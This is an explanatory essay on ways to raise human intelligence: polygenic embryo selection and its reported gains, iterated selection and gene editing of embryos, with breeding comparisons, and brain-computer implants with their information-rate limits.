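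The studies disagree more about how much accuracy scores lose when they are used to compare siblings. A contributor to RiotIQ, an online forum about intelligence testing, summarised another recent sibling study as showing that scores lose half their predictive power. If the Herasight score lost half of the variance it explains, choosing among ten embryos would gain about 6 points. If it lost half of its effect, the gain would be little more than 4. Different scores, tests and ages probably explain part of the difference between the studies. Independent researchers could settle the disagreement by testing the Herasight score on a new set of siblings.

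Outsiders can't fully check the score's reported accuracy, because the company has kept the algorithm secret. The journal's reviewers all asked for it at first, and one recommended rejecting the paper without it. The editors published the paper anyway, but warned that nobody could independently verify the reported accuracy. The researchers repeated their analysis with a score that anyone can build from public data, and its predictions held up similarly well between siblings. This supports their claim that most of the effect is genetic, but doesn't confirm that the secret score is as accurate as they report.

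Nucleus reports larger-scale evidence. According to InfoVaticana, the company trained its system, Vitruvian, which reads more than seven million genetic markers, on more than a million people and checked it on more than 40,000 siblings. If the company measured accuracy properly in that many siblings, chance errors should be very small. But a large sample wouldn't correct the result if the company made a mistaken assumption about how people choose partners, which is Pachter's objection.

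According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Herasight entered the market in 2025 claiming a gain of 6 to 9 points and accused Nucleus of making misleading and unreliable predictions. Herasight's later study supports the lower half of that range for ten embryos. Although the two companies disagree about each other's science, they now project nearly the same gain, which is mildly reassuring about the estimate.

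### Few embryos, and not all of them survive

Most couples have fewer than ten embryos. Branwen puts the typical number at around five, which reduces the expected gain to 5.4 points. The best embryo may also fail to implant or end in a miscarriage, and the parents then have to use the next best.

Suppose each of five embryos has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the parents try them in order of their scores. Half of the couples have a child from their first choice. A quarter have one from their second choice, whose expected advantage is less than half as large, and some have one from an embryo with an average or lower score. Among couples who have a child, the average gain is about 3 points. With ten embryos, it would be about 5.

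Parents who already need IVF would only have to pay for the scores, which Komando says cost about $6,000. Others would also have to go through hormone treatment and egg retrieval for a gain of perhaps 3 IQ points. They could repeat the treatment to collect more embryos, but each round adds less to the expected IQ than the one before.

Many parents will care about more than intelligence. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, as well as traits such as height and eye colour. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If parents give equal weight to intelligence and one unrelated trait, the expected IQ gain from choosing among ten embryos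 falls from 7.1 points to 5.0.

### Would the children really be smarter?

The first baby from this kind of embryo screening was born in mid-2020, so the oldest such children are about six, and nobody has yet been able to follow a group of them to adulthood. Critics can fairly say that the companies are selling a prediction about adults that no one has checked in anyone selected this way.

Sibling studies are a good substitute. Each child randomly receives one of a parent's two copies of a gene, so comparing siblings is like a natural experiment. If the sibling with the higher genetic score usually does better on tests, the inherited variants, or others close to them, are very likely the cause. Choosing the embryo with the higher score should then have the same effect. The British siblings in the Herasight-linked study were mostly born between the late 1930s and 1970, and the Americans in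 the 2000s. The score worked about as well in both groups, which is some evidence that it will keep working as schools and homes change.

The prediction for any one child is still very uncertain, because the score explains only 19 percent of the variance among siblings. Among ten embryos, the one with the top score would have the highest IQ only about one time in four. Nearly 30 percent of the time, it would have a lower IQ than a randomly chosen sibling. The average gain is real, but parents who spend thousands of dollars may well be disappointed.

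Families without European ancestry can expect smaller gains. Geneticists have trained most scores on Europeans, and many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited along with nearby variants that do. These patterns of inheritance differ between populations, so a marker that is useful in one group can be misleading in another. In the Herasight-linked study, the effect of the score was 34 percent smaller in African Americans than in European Americans and 41 percent smaller in East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American sample had only 136 people. At those rates, a gain of 7.4 points would become 4.9 or 4.4. According to Merchant, education scores do even worse, with almost no predictive power among people of colour. Larger studies in other populations would close much of the gap.

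Selecting for intelligence could also have harmful side effects, because some variants associated with higher intelligence or more education are also associated with autism or anorexia. The Herasight researchers looked at 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favorable results. Children with higher scores had fewer psychotic-like and ADHD symptoms, and no increase in autistic traits. But the researchers compared unrelated children, so richer or healthier families could explain some of the benefits. The comparisons between siblings covered 19 diseases and found no clear harm, but they included too few cases to draw firm conclusions about rare conditions or diseases of old age. A large harmful side effect from a single round of selection now looks unlikely, since the couple could have had the same embryo without selection.

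### What professional bodies and the advertising watchdog have said

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, says clinics should not yet offer patients polygenic testing of embryos, Komando reports. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has also warned that the practice is moving too fast on too little evidence. Both groups are asking whether the tests are ready for patients, which is a harder standard to meet than working on average. A doctor has to consider whether couples will understand the uncertainty, and whether they might discard a healthy embryo because of a small difference in score.

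On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change advertisements suggesting that it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. The division also found that the company had overstated its accuracy in predicting disease risk, height and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal.

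The arithmetic supports the decision. If a company's top-scoring embryo is the cleverest of ten only a quarter of the time, the company can't accurately pick the cleverest, even if its customers gain 7 points on average. But the division's recommendations are not law, and companies can keep selling the scores with more careful wording. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) argued that the field desperately needs regulation.

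### How many more brilliant researchers?

A gain of 7 points matters more at the top of the scale than in the middle. If average couples each chose the best of ten embryos and that embryo always survived, their children would be more than three times as likely as people in the general population to have an IQ above 145. The share of children above 145 is a more useful measure than the average gain because the improvement loop depends on the people who would go on to do difficult research.

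The effect on a whole country would still be small, because few people use IVF. About 2 percent of American babies are now conceived this way. If all their parents selected for intelligence under these ideal conditions, the number of Americans born each year who would reach an IQ of 145 would rise by about 5 percent. With five embryos and normal losses, it would rise by 1 to 2 percent. Hiring a few more scientists would help neuroscience as much, and about two decades sooner.

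## Could gene editing or repeated selection go much further?

Choosing among ten embryos adds only about 7 IQ points because one couple's embryos don't differ very much and few couples can produce more than ten. Selecting over several generations in the laboratory, or rewriting an embryo's DNA directly, would get around both limits. In theory, these methods could add 50 points or more, and long breeding records in maize and chickens suggest that useful genetic differences would not run out soon. But neither method is ready for people, mainly because biologists can't yet make a healthy cell with the genome they want.

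### How much range is unused

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, and everyone carries a mixture of favourable and unfavourable versions. Suppose there are 10,000 variants with equal effects, and both versions of each are equally common. A person has two copies of each variant, so the number of favourable copies is like the number of heads in 20,000 coin tosses, which is almost always within about 200 of 10,000. If heritability is 0.6, each favourable copy adds about 0.16 IQ points. Someone with 200 more favourable copies than average would be about 33 points above average, and someone with all 20,000 would be more than 1,600 points above average.

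The sum shows that living people have only a small fraction of the possible genetic combinations, although an IQ of 1,700 is meaningless and the effects would surely stop adding up long before then. Height also depends on many small genetic effects. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical common variant changes height by a millimetre or less, while a score combining about 12,000 places in the genome has a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres.

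Natural selection hasn't used up this range because a variant worth a sixth of an IQ point hardly changes how many children someone has, so both versions can stay common.

### Several generations in a dish

In iterated embryo selection, technicians would make embryos from several couples, score them, and grow stem cells from the best ones. They would turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Each generation might take months instead of decades.

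Each round of selection would add about as much as the first, as long as the embryos kept varying genetically. With current polygenic scores, five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most about 35 IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom, who assumed a much better score, gave upper limits of 65 points for five rounds and 130 for ten, and expected diminishing returns to keep the real gains lower.

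The method needs many founders. If all the embryos came from one couple, the second round would cross brothers with sisters, and the inbreeding would expose harmful recessive genes. If none of the founders were related, a child from the fifth round would have 32 founders and get about 3 percent of its DNA from each. Each founder would be as genetically distant from the child as a great-great-great-grandparent, which many would-be parents would not accept.

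The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan made mouse eggs this way in 2016 and bred healthy pups, though few of the embryos survived. Eggs and sperm carry patterns of chemical marks that help switch genes on and off, and an embryo with the wrong pattern usually dies or develops abnormally. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls getting a cell into the right state the main bottleneck for genetic methods.

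Biologists have made some progress towards making human eggs and sperm from other cells. In 2024 Mitinori Saitou's group in Kyoto got human cells to shed their old epigenetic marks and multiply more than ten-billion-fold, but the cells didn't develop into eggs or sperm. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon moved the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and made them discard half their chromosomes. Of the 82 resulting eggs, about 9 percent grew into six-day-old embryos after fertilisation, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The technique also uses up one donated egg for each egg it makes, so it wouldn't increase the supply of eggs.

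Benson-Tilsen describes a faster variant that would skip the embryos. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes into a single new set. If biologists could make cultured cells go through meiosis and keep growing afterwards, they could score thousands of them, fuse the best two and repeat. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could give more than ten standard deviations of selection in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. The estimate depends on a method for inducing meiosis that nobody had developed when he wrote.

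Chromosome selection would produce a larger gain from just two parents. Each parent has two copies of 23 chromosomes and passes on one of each, usually after mixing the two. Suppose technicians could pick the better copy every time. The better of two random draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so making all 46 choices this way would raise the child's score by about 3.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for the best of ten embryos. At the accuracy of current scores, that is about 24 IQ points. A couple would need to choose among some 70 trillion embryos to do as well by ordinary selection.

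The missing step here is mechanical. Biologists can move a single chromosome from one cell to another, but this method requires assembling 46 chosen ones without damaging them. Chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm would already carry the right chemical marks, but reading a sperm's DNA destroys the sperm.

### Where the 50 points come from

Benson-Tilsen estimates how much selecting embryos on a score would raise IQ. The correlation between a score and a trait is the square root of the share of variance the score explains. He cites a score that explains just over 12 percent of the variance in intelligence and rounds this down to one ninth, which gives a correlation of one third. Raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise its expected IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points at 15 points per standard deviation. If the score explained 19 percent of the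 variance, as the companies' figures imply, the same selection would add about 65 points.

Ten standard deviations of selection equals about nine rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos. The calculation assumes that the score measures real effects of the child's own genes. If the score's effect were half as large between siblings, the gain would be only 25 points. The score must also stay accurate from round to round, but every reshuffling of the chromosomes separates some of its markers from the variants that affect intelligence.

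The most important assumption is that effects keep adding up far outside the observed range. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²³ would have a score ten standard deviations above average, so nobody ever has. The predicted IQ of 150, however, is not extraordinary. With a genetic standard deviation of 11.6 points, a 50-point genetic advantage is 4.3 standard deviations, and roughly 65,000 living people should have one. Their advantage comes from a different mixture of variants, many of which current scores don't include, but their existence shows that a human brain can work well with that much genetic advantage.

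Benson-Tilsen wants to go much further and create many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 105 IQ points. That would take nine genetic standard deviations, more than any human has ever had by chance, so we can't tell from human evidence whether the effects of the genetic variants would still add up. But breeders have pushed other species that far.

### What a century of breeding used up

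In 1896, C. G. Hopkins at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the amount of oil and protein in its kernels. Each year, he and his successors analysed the ears in each line and planted seed from about the best fifth (in recent decades, 12 ears out of 60). *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the results up to 2005, after 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein.

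Neither high line had reached a limit. Oil rose from under 5 percent of the kernel to about 22 percent, and protein from 11 percent to about 27 percent. By generation 61, the high-oil and low-oil lines differed by 34 standard deviations of the original population. Both high lines had exceeded the levels found in any unselected maize, and Dudley concludes that progress was much greater than anyone could have predicted from the variation in the original plants.

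Hanson was right that improvement gets harder. In the first nine generations of maize selection, half of the selected parents' advantage in oil appeared in their offspring, but by generations 59 to 88 only 8 percent did. Even so, the yearly gain fell by only about a quarter in more than a century, from 2.2 grams per kilogram to 1.6, probably because the ears had come to vary more and breeders could choose ones further above the average. In the growth model, nearly steady progress from constant effort means a difficulty exponent of about 1, or slightly more.

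The two low lines did stop falling. The low-oil line ended up with almost no oil, and the low-protein line levelled off at about 5 percent protein. The geneticist Hill thinks that 5 percent is close to the minimum for a living seed (*Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals*).

Geneticists disagree about why the high lines kept responding to selection. Dudley's estimates suggest that at least 69 genes affect oil and 173 affect protein, and that the favourable versions were rare at first. Some variants may also have had an effect only in combination with other genes. Hill emphasises new mutations, since mice that started out genetically identical still diverged in weight by about 20 percent of the mean after 50 generations of selection. Mutation would contribute little in five or ten laboratory generations. But intelligence involves far more variants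 than maize oil does, so selection in humans should have more variation to draw on from the start.

The gains also depended on the environment. When farmers added nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line's gain per generation nearly doubled, because genes for making more protein had little effect while the plants were short of nitrogen. Children with unusual genetic potential might likewise need unusual schooling to benefit from it.

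Broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, changed even faster. Researchers fed a modern diet to a 2001 commercial breed and a breed kept unselected since 1957. At six weeks, the modern males weighed 2.9 kilograms, compared with 0.64 kilograms for the old ones. On the 1957 diet, the modern birds were still almost four times as heavy as the old ones. Growth was still improving by more than 2 percent a year in the 1990s.

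These gains had drawbacks. The modern chickens were more likely to die by six weeks (3.6 percent against 2.1 percent), and their leg problems worsened until breeders began selecting for healthy legs. By 2005, the birds in one company's lines had slightly better legs than their 1972 ancestors. American Holstein cows doubled their milk yield in about fifty years, with roughly half of the increase due to genetics, while dairy cows' fertility fell by about 1 percent a year. In the high-oil maize, starch fell from 44 to 34 percent of the kernel over 35 generations, because a kernel with more oil has less room for anything else.

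The chicken breeders could correct the leg problems because they had seen birds limp. Someone running iterated embryo selection would see only genetic scores for several generations, and any side effect the scores did not predict would first appear in a child. This is a good reason to stop after a few rounds and wait, even if the laboratory could continue.

Racehorses are the strongest evidence for a plateau. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have hardly changed since about 1950, and greyhounds show a similar pattern. Yet breeders favour winners as sires, and studies have put the heritability of racing performance at almost 50 percent, so high heritability and strong selection don't guarantee progress. Hill's favourite explanation is that all new mutations make horses slower, but he calls it weak and admits he doesn't know why times have levelled off.

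How much further editing or selection could go depends on whether intelligence is more like oil content in maize or speed in horses. Wild maize gained nothing from kernels that were one-fifth oil, but slow wild horses got eaten, so evolution may already have brought horses close to their maximum speed. Intelligence probably lies in between, because it helped our ancestors but also required more food and made childbirth harder, which matters less now. The genetic differences among living people also suggest room for a gain of at least 50 IQ points. Far beyond that, intelligence could well run into a limit, as speed may have in racehorses.

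### Editing the largest effects first

Editing could in principle reach the same genomes in one step, starting with the variants with the largest effects. The table gives an idealised example that assumes 10,000 common variants with effect sizes distributed like half a bell curve, a heritability of 0.6, perfect knowledge of every effect, and no interactions. At each site, the average embryo has one unfavourable copy to replace.

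| Sites edited | Total gain in IQ points | Gain per site in this step |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Next 90 | 48 | 0.46 |
| Next 900 | 339 | 0.32 |
| Last 9,000 | 1,311 | 0.11 |

The returns fall at every step, as Hanson would expect, but slowly enough that the thousandth edit still adds about 40 percent as much as the first. The totals are far too high to believe because they assume that effects add up without limit. Still, the first two rows show why editing attracts people who find embryo selection too weak. A hundred perfect edits would do as much as Benson-Tilsen's ten standard deviations of selection.

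Returns fall faster when a few variants have large effects. Visscher and colleagues modelled edits for several diseases, again starting with the largest effects. Replacing the high-risk version of the APOE gene with a protective one lowers the predicted lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 percent to 2.9 percent. Nine more edits lower it to just under 0.6 percent, so the first edit removes almost as much risk as the other nine. Ten edits cut the predicted risk of coronary artery disease from 6 percent to 0.1 percent, but cut the risk of depression only from 15 percent to 9 percent. Intelligence is probably more like depression, because it has no common variants with large effects.

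These predictions assume that geneticists know which variants cause the differences, and mostly they don't. Selection works without this knowledge because an embryo inherits a whole stretch of DNA, including the causal variant. Editing may do nothing if it changes only a marker that is usually inherited with that variant. For a trait measured on a scale, the gain shrinks in proportion to the share of edits made at the wrong sites. If only one in three chosen sites is causal, a hundred edits would add about 16 points instead of 48, with the same risk of damage.

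A causal variant may also affect other traits. Some variants protect against one disease but raise the risk of another. Nobody can predict how a new combination of hundreds of variants will affect development before birth. Visscher and colleagues note that most genetic variation is additive, which suggests that interactions between genes may not matter much. But harmful interactions between two rare variants could easily have gone unnoticed, since hardly anyone carries both.

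Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of variants might be possible in about thirty years. Shai Carmi, Hank Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), arguing that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Visscher and colleagues also say that such editing isn't feasible now, so the two sides agree on more than the reply's title suggests. The critics' case is even stronger for intelligence, which Visscher's team didn't model.

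### What happened in real embryos

The best recent evidence on editing errors comes from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. Ordinary CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) reports that early human embryos repair such breaks much less reliably than single-strand damage and can lose whole chromosomes as a result. Base editors change one letter and cut only one strand.

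In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (2026), Jerabek, Kim and colleagues tried base editing on a cholesterol gene, PCSK9, and on two neighbouring blood genes. When they injected the editor as a protein, 61 percent of the cells they tested had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, 23 percent in one copy, and 16 percent in neither. About a third of the embryos developed normally for several days. When the researchers instead injected RNA instructions for making the editor, none of 19 embryos got past the first few divisions.

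For a trait with thousands of variants, a missed edit only makes the child's gain slightly smaller. The editor changed about 73 percent of the copies, so roughly a quarter of the benefit would be lost. But seven of the nine embryos suitable for the test were mosaics, meaning their cells had different edits. Doctors check an embryo by taking cells from the part that becomes the placenta, so they couldn't tell which edits the child's own cells contained. Jerabek and colleagues think that editing within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation, before the embryo copies its DNA, would avoid the problem.

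Unintended edits are more worrying because they accumulate. Each target needs its own guide, a short piece of RNA that leads the editor to the right place. The PCSK9 guide caused detectable changes at only one other site, in less than 1 percent of the DNA copies. The guide for the blood genes caused changes at 11 of the 14 other sites the researchers suspected, and the worst site changed in about 37 percent of the copies. If someone made a thousand edits and only one guide in ten was that bad, the child could have more than a thousand unplanned changes. Careful testing of guides would prevent many of these changes, but testing a thousand guides together in living embryos would be a huge task.

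Another 2026 experiment, *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, found the intended edit in 85 percent of samples from the outer layer of week-old embryos, but only 37 percent had it in both copies of the gene. In 10 of 12 embryos, the editor had also changed a DNA letter three places away from the target.

The Columbia team's first paper, released in June before peer review, reported no large deletions from base editing. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* argued that the early release and excited news coverage risked making the technique look safer than the evidence supported. The criticism looks justified. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, the version published in *Nature* in September found that base editing did cause large deletions, though much less often than CRISPR. Egli says nobody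 can currently use the method safely to have children.

By late 2026, biologists could edit two or three sites in an embryo, with mixed results. A project to raise intelligence would first have to identify which sites to edit, and would then need to edit at least a hundred of them.

### Editing adult brains

If doctors could edit adult brain cells, the patients could consent and go straight back to work. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many of the relevant genes act before adulthood, and editing them later can't reopen the childhood periods when the brain learns most easily.

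Partial failures also compound. Suppose an editor reaches 60 percent of the relevant cells, 70 percent of the edits work in each, and half the effect of the variants is still available in adulthood. The adult would get about a fifth of what an embryo would gain from the same edits, so edits that would add 50 points in an embryo would add about 10 in an adult.

The missing step is delivering the edits to the brain. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease, in late 2023, as The New World reports. Doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them and put them back, which they can't do with a brain. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare metabolic disease with a base editor made for him alone, but that editor went to the liver, which readily takes up particles from the blood. Getting hundreds of guide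 RNAs into billions of neurons, while damaging very few of the cells, is much harder.

### What the law allows

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, from a group critical of the practice, reports that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit making children from edited embryos. Since 2015, the US Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. British law also prevents clinics from using laboratory-made eggs or sperm, which rules out iterated embryo selection there even without editing.

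Companies are interested anyway. Biopolitical Times' *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* describes an embryo-editing start-up that the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched in 2026, after leaving an earlier one. Visscher and colleagues cite an international survey in which 64 percent of respondents in India favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. They suggest that if one country allowed it, others might follow for fear of being outcompeted.

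## Could linking brains to computers make people much smarter?

Unlike embryo editing, a brain implant could improve a working scientist, perhaps within weeks. Dozens of paralysed people have received implants, and some can now move a cursor about as fast as other people can with a mouse. But no implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent. A faster link to a computer probably wouldn't either, because eyes and hands already carry information about as fast as people can think. AI assistants help researchers more than any implant does and require no surgery, but most of the added ability is in the machine.

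### What implants can do now

A neuron fires by producing a brief electrical pulse, which an electrode very close to it can detect. In most trials, surgeons place electrodes in a part of the brain that controls movement, and the patient tries to move a hand or say a word. Software learns which pattern of pulses goes with each attempt and turns later patterns into cursor movements or text. An electrode can also write to the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Writing is much cruder than reading because the current sets off many neurons at once.

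Companies differ mainly in how much surgical risk they accept for a clearer signal. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses a robot to insert flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the brain. Paradromics inserts 421 fine wires. Synchron passes a mesh with 16 electrodes through a vein, which avoids opening the skull but gives a weaker signal. Precision Neuroscience slides a thin film onto the brain's surface through a narrow slit, and G-MedTech's *Precision Neuroscience Demonstrates First High-Bandwidth Brain-Computer Interface Without Open Surgery* reports a first test in five patients who were having brain surgery anyway. In China, StairMed began a trial of a 64-channel implant in 2025, and its first patient, who had lost all four limbs, learned to play chess on a computer. Merge Labs, a start-up that OpenAI helped fund in January 2026, hopes to replace electrodes with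 ultrasound and specially designed molecules.

A man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, has used a speech implant in everyday life for almost two years. He uses it at home to talk and work without researchers present (UC Davis Health, 2026). According to Particle News, surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in July 2023, and he has since produced nearly 2 million words at an average of 56 words a minute. In controlled tests, the system got more than 99 percent of words right. Another implant lets people type by trying to move their fingers. Mass General Brigham reports that it performed well in both people who tested it, and Live in the Future reports a speed of 110 characters a minute.

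Engineers use bits per second to compare such devices with healthy hands and voices. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) count English text as about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. The table uses their figure.

| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
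|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted finger movements | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Implant, attempted speech | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Clear narration | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Cursor control looks faster. According to Neuralink figures reported in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), able-bodied people use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and one Neuralink participant passed 10 within a week. But cursor tests usually count every target as equally likely, so their results are not comparable with the table. Neuralink's text speed, which Live in the Future gives as 40 words a minute, is only 3.3 bits per second. Mouse speeds for able-bodied people also vary from test to test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, an ordinary mouse carried about 5 to 6 bits per second,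 and an interface that needs no surgery carried less than 0.5. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second, but that is a benchmark for the device, not the speed at which a patient communicated.

Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had implanted more than 30 people by November 2026, when American regulators let it begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. The trials listed on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are all for people with paralysis, severe speech problems or poor vision. Regaining speech can transform a patient's life, but it doesn't make the patient better at neuroscience than before the illness.

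### Implants that improve memory

The best evidence that an implant can raise mental ability comes from experiments on memory. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw an image and then had to pick it out from several others after a short delay. The researchers used a computer model to work out how firing in one part of the hippocampus predicted firing in the next part when the patient remembered correctly. They then stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern while the patient memorised new images. Patients performed 37 percent better with stimulation than without it, and 35 percent better in a harder test of images they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier.

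Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) improved 25 patients' recall of word lists by about 15 percent. A computer stimulated the side of the brain only when brain activity suggested that the patient was about to forget a word. The timing seems to matter, because memory got worse when Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in 49 patients without adjusting to their brain activity.

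These experiments may have repaired damaged memories instead of improving healthy ones, since epilepsy often harms memory. Hampson's group later tested a related method on 14 patients. Stimulation significantly changed performance in about 22 percent of the combinations of patient and image type, with nearly two improvements for every decline. It had the most effect on patients with impaired memories, as Algernon's law would predict. Remembering more pictures is also very different from reasoning better, and memory training has failed to improve reasoning.

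### The ten-bit limit

Beyond restoring speech, Musk wants a link fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI, and he has said that fingers are too slow for this. Zheng and Meister answer that the brain is the limit, not the fingers, because people process only about 10 bits per second at almost any task.

Zheng and Meister's best evidence comes from tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A recent record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second while his hands did very little. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising binary digits over five minutes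 is 4.9 bits per second. These rates are not much higher than the rate for typing, which suggests that slow hands are not what holds people back. They therefore predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well.

The figure is approximate. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, and part of the spread depends on how much information each method assigns to predictable words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in the New York Times (2024), objected that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking. But he accepted their argument for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for research. Even a limit of 50 bits per second would be far below the millions that Musk's plan seems to require.

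Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that fast links are still worth building. An implant needs many channels to pick out a simple intention from noisy brain activity, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number contains very little information. Fast links could also give blind people something closer to real sight than a spoken description. But Angle concedes, against his commercial interest, that more sensory input is unlikely to make anyone think faster.

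Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014). People don't need a cable in the brain to use the internet, because the eye already sends the brain millions of bits per second and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. Sending in more data would not help much unless the rest of the brain could also process it faster. For example, a neuroscientist's screen can already show her papers far faster than she can understand them.

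Sending information out of the brain faster is no more promising. An average typist, at 51 words a minute, could type a 6,000-word scientific paper in about two hours, but the research behind it may take years. Even if typing and clicking took up a tenth of a researcher's week, an instant link would raise the researcher's productivity by only 11 percent, and further improvements to the link would add nothing.

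In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) expects extra electrodes to bring early gains, followed by strongly diminishing returns. More channels reduce errors and let software predict a word before the user finishes selecting it. But the brain also prepares words that a person decides not to say, so the user has to confirm what the software has read, which takes time. Jiang allows that the brain might contain a faster stream of ideas that natural speech never reveals. An implant that let someone express meaningful thoughts faster than anyone can talk would be good evidence of such a stream, but the speech implant in the table reaches only about a third of normal narration speed.

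The ten-bit estimate measures how fast people choose between alternatives, not how good their choices are. A mathematician who spends a year finding one line of proof outputs close to zero bits per second. An implant could therefore make people much smarter without exceeding the limit by improving the thinking that comes before the output. For example, it might let a person follow several lines of thought at once. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and that nobody knows why a brain with so many neurons works this way.

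### Connecting brain regions, or two brains

Some proposals would add connections inside the brain instead of speeding up its link to the outside world. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen notes that about half of the human brain is white matter, the long fibres that carry signals between regions, compared with roughly a tenth of a rodent's. These fibres use a lot of space and energy, so they presumably do something valuable. Benson-Tilsen suggests wiring together electrodes in several regions, which would carry signals faster than nerve fibres and take up less room.

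This approach has an advantage over connecting a brain to a computer. Programmers don't know how to write code that would help a person think, because nobody understands how neurons represent ideas. Neurons in two brain regions might learn to use a new connection by themselves, as they do during normal development. But they might fail to, because natural synapses carry signals back to the sending neuron and electrodes would not.

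Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, the ten doublings needed to get from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to a million would take about seventy years. Well-funded companies may move faster, but current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* adds that manufacturing constraints and safety limits on power and electric charge keep implants far below millions of channels.

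It is also unclear how much extra connections would help. About 200 million fibres join the two halves of the brain, and surgeons have cut them in some people with severe epilepsy. The patients have trouble with tasks that require both halves to share information, but Michael Gazzaniga (2000), who studied them for decades, reported that their verbal intelligence stayed intact. If removing 200 million connections has so little effect on verbal IQ, adding one million might not do much either. The comparison is imperfect, because the patients' brains were already abnormal and new links between other regions could matter more, but anyone who proposes risky surgery to add connections should address it.

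The neurologist Serruya (2026), in *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, thinks the brain's own circuits matter more than the capacity of its link to a computer. Humans have many more circuits than chimpanzees for processing information internally, but not better eyes or faster fingers. He compares adding channels to the link to giving a solo violinist more strings in the hope of getting an orchestra. For people who have lost brain tissue to a stroke, he proposes an external "auxiliary brain" made of electronics or living neurons. He would first test simple versions on epilepsy patients to find out whether reconnecting regions is enough or the device has to do some of the processing itself. If it does, healthy people who wanted to become smarter would probably need extra processing too.

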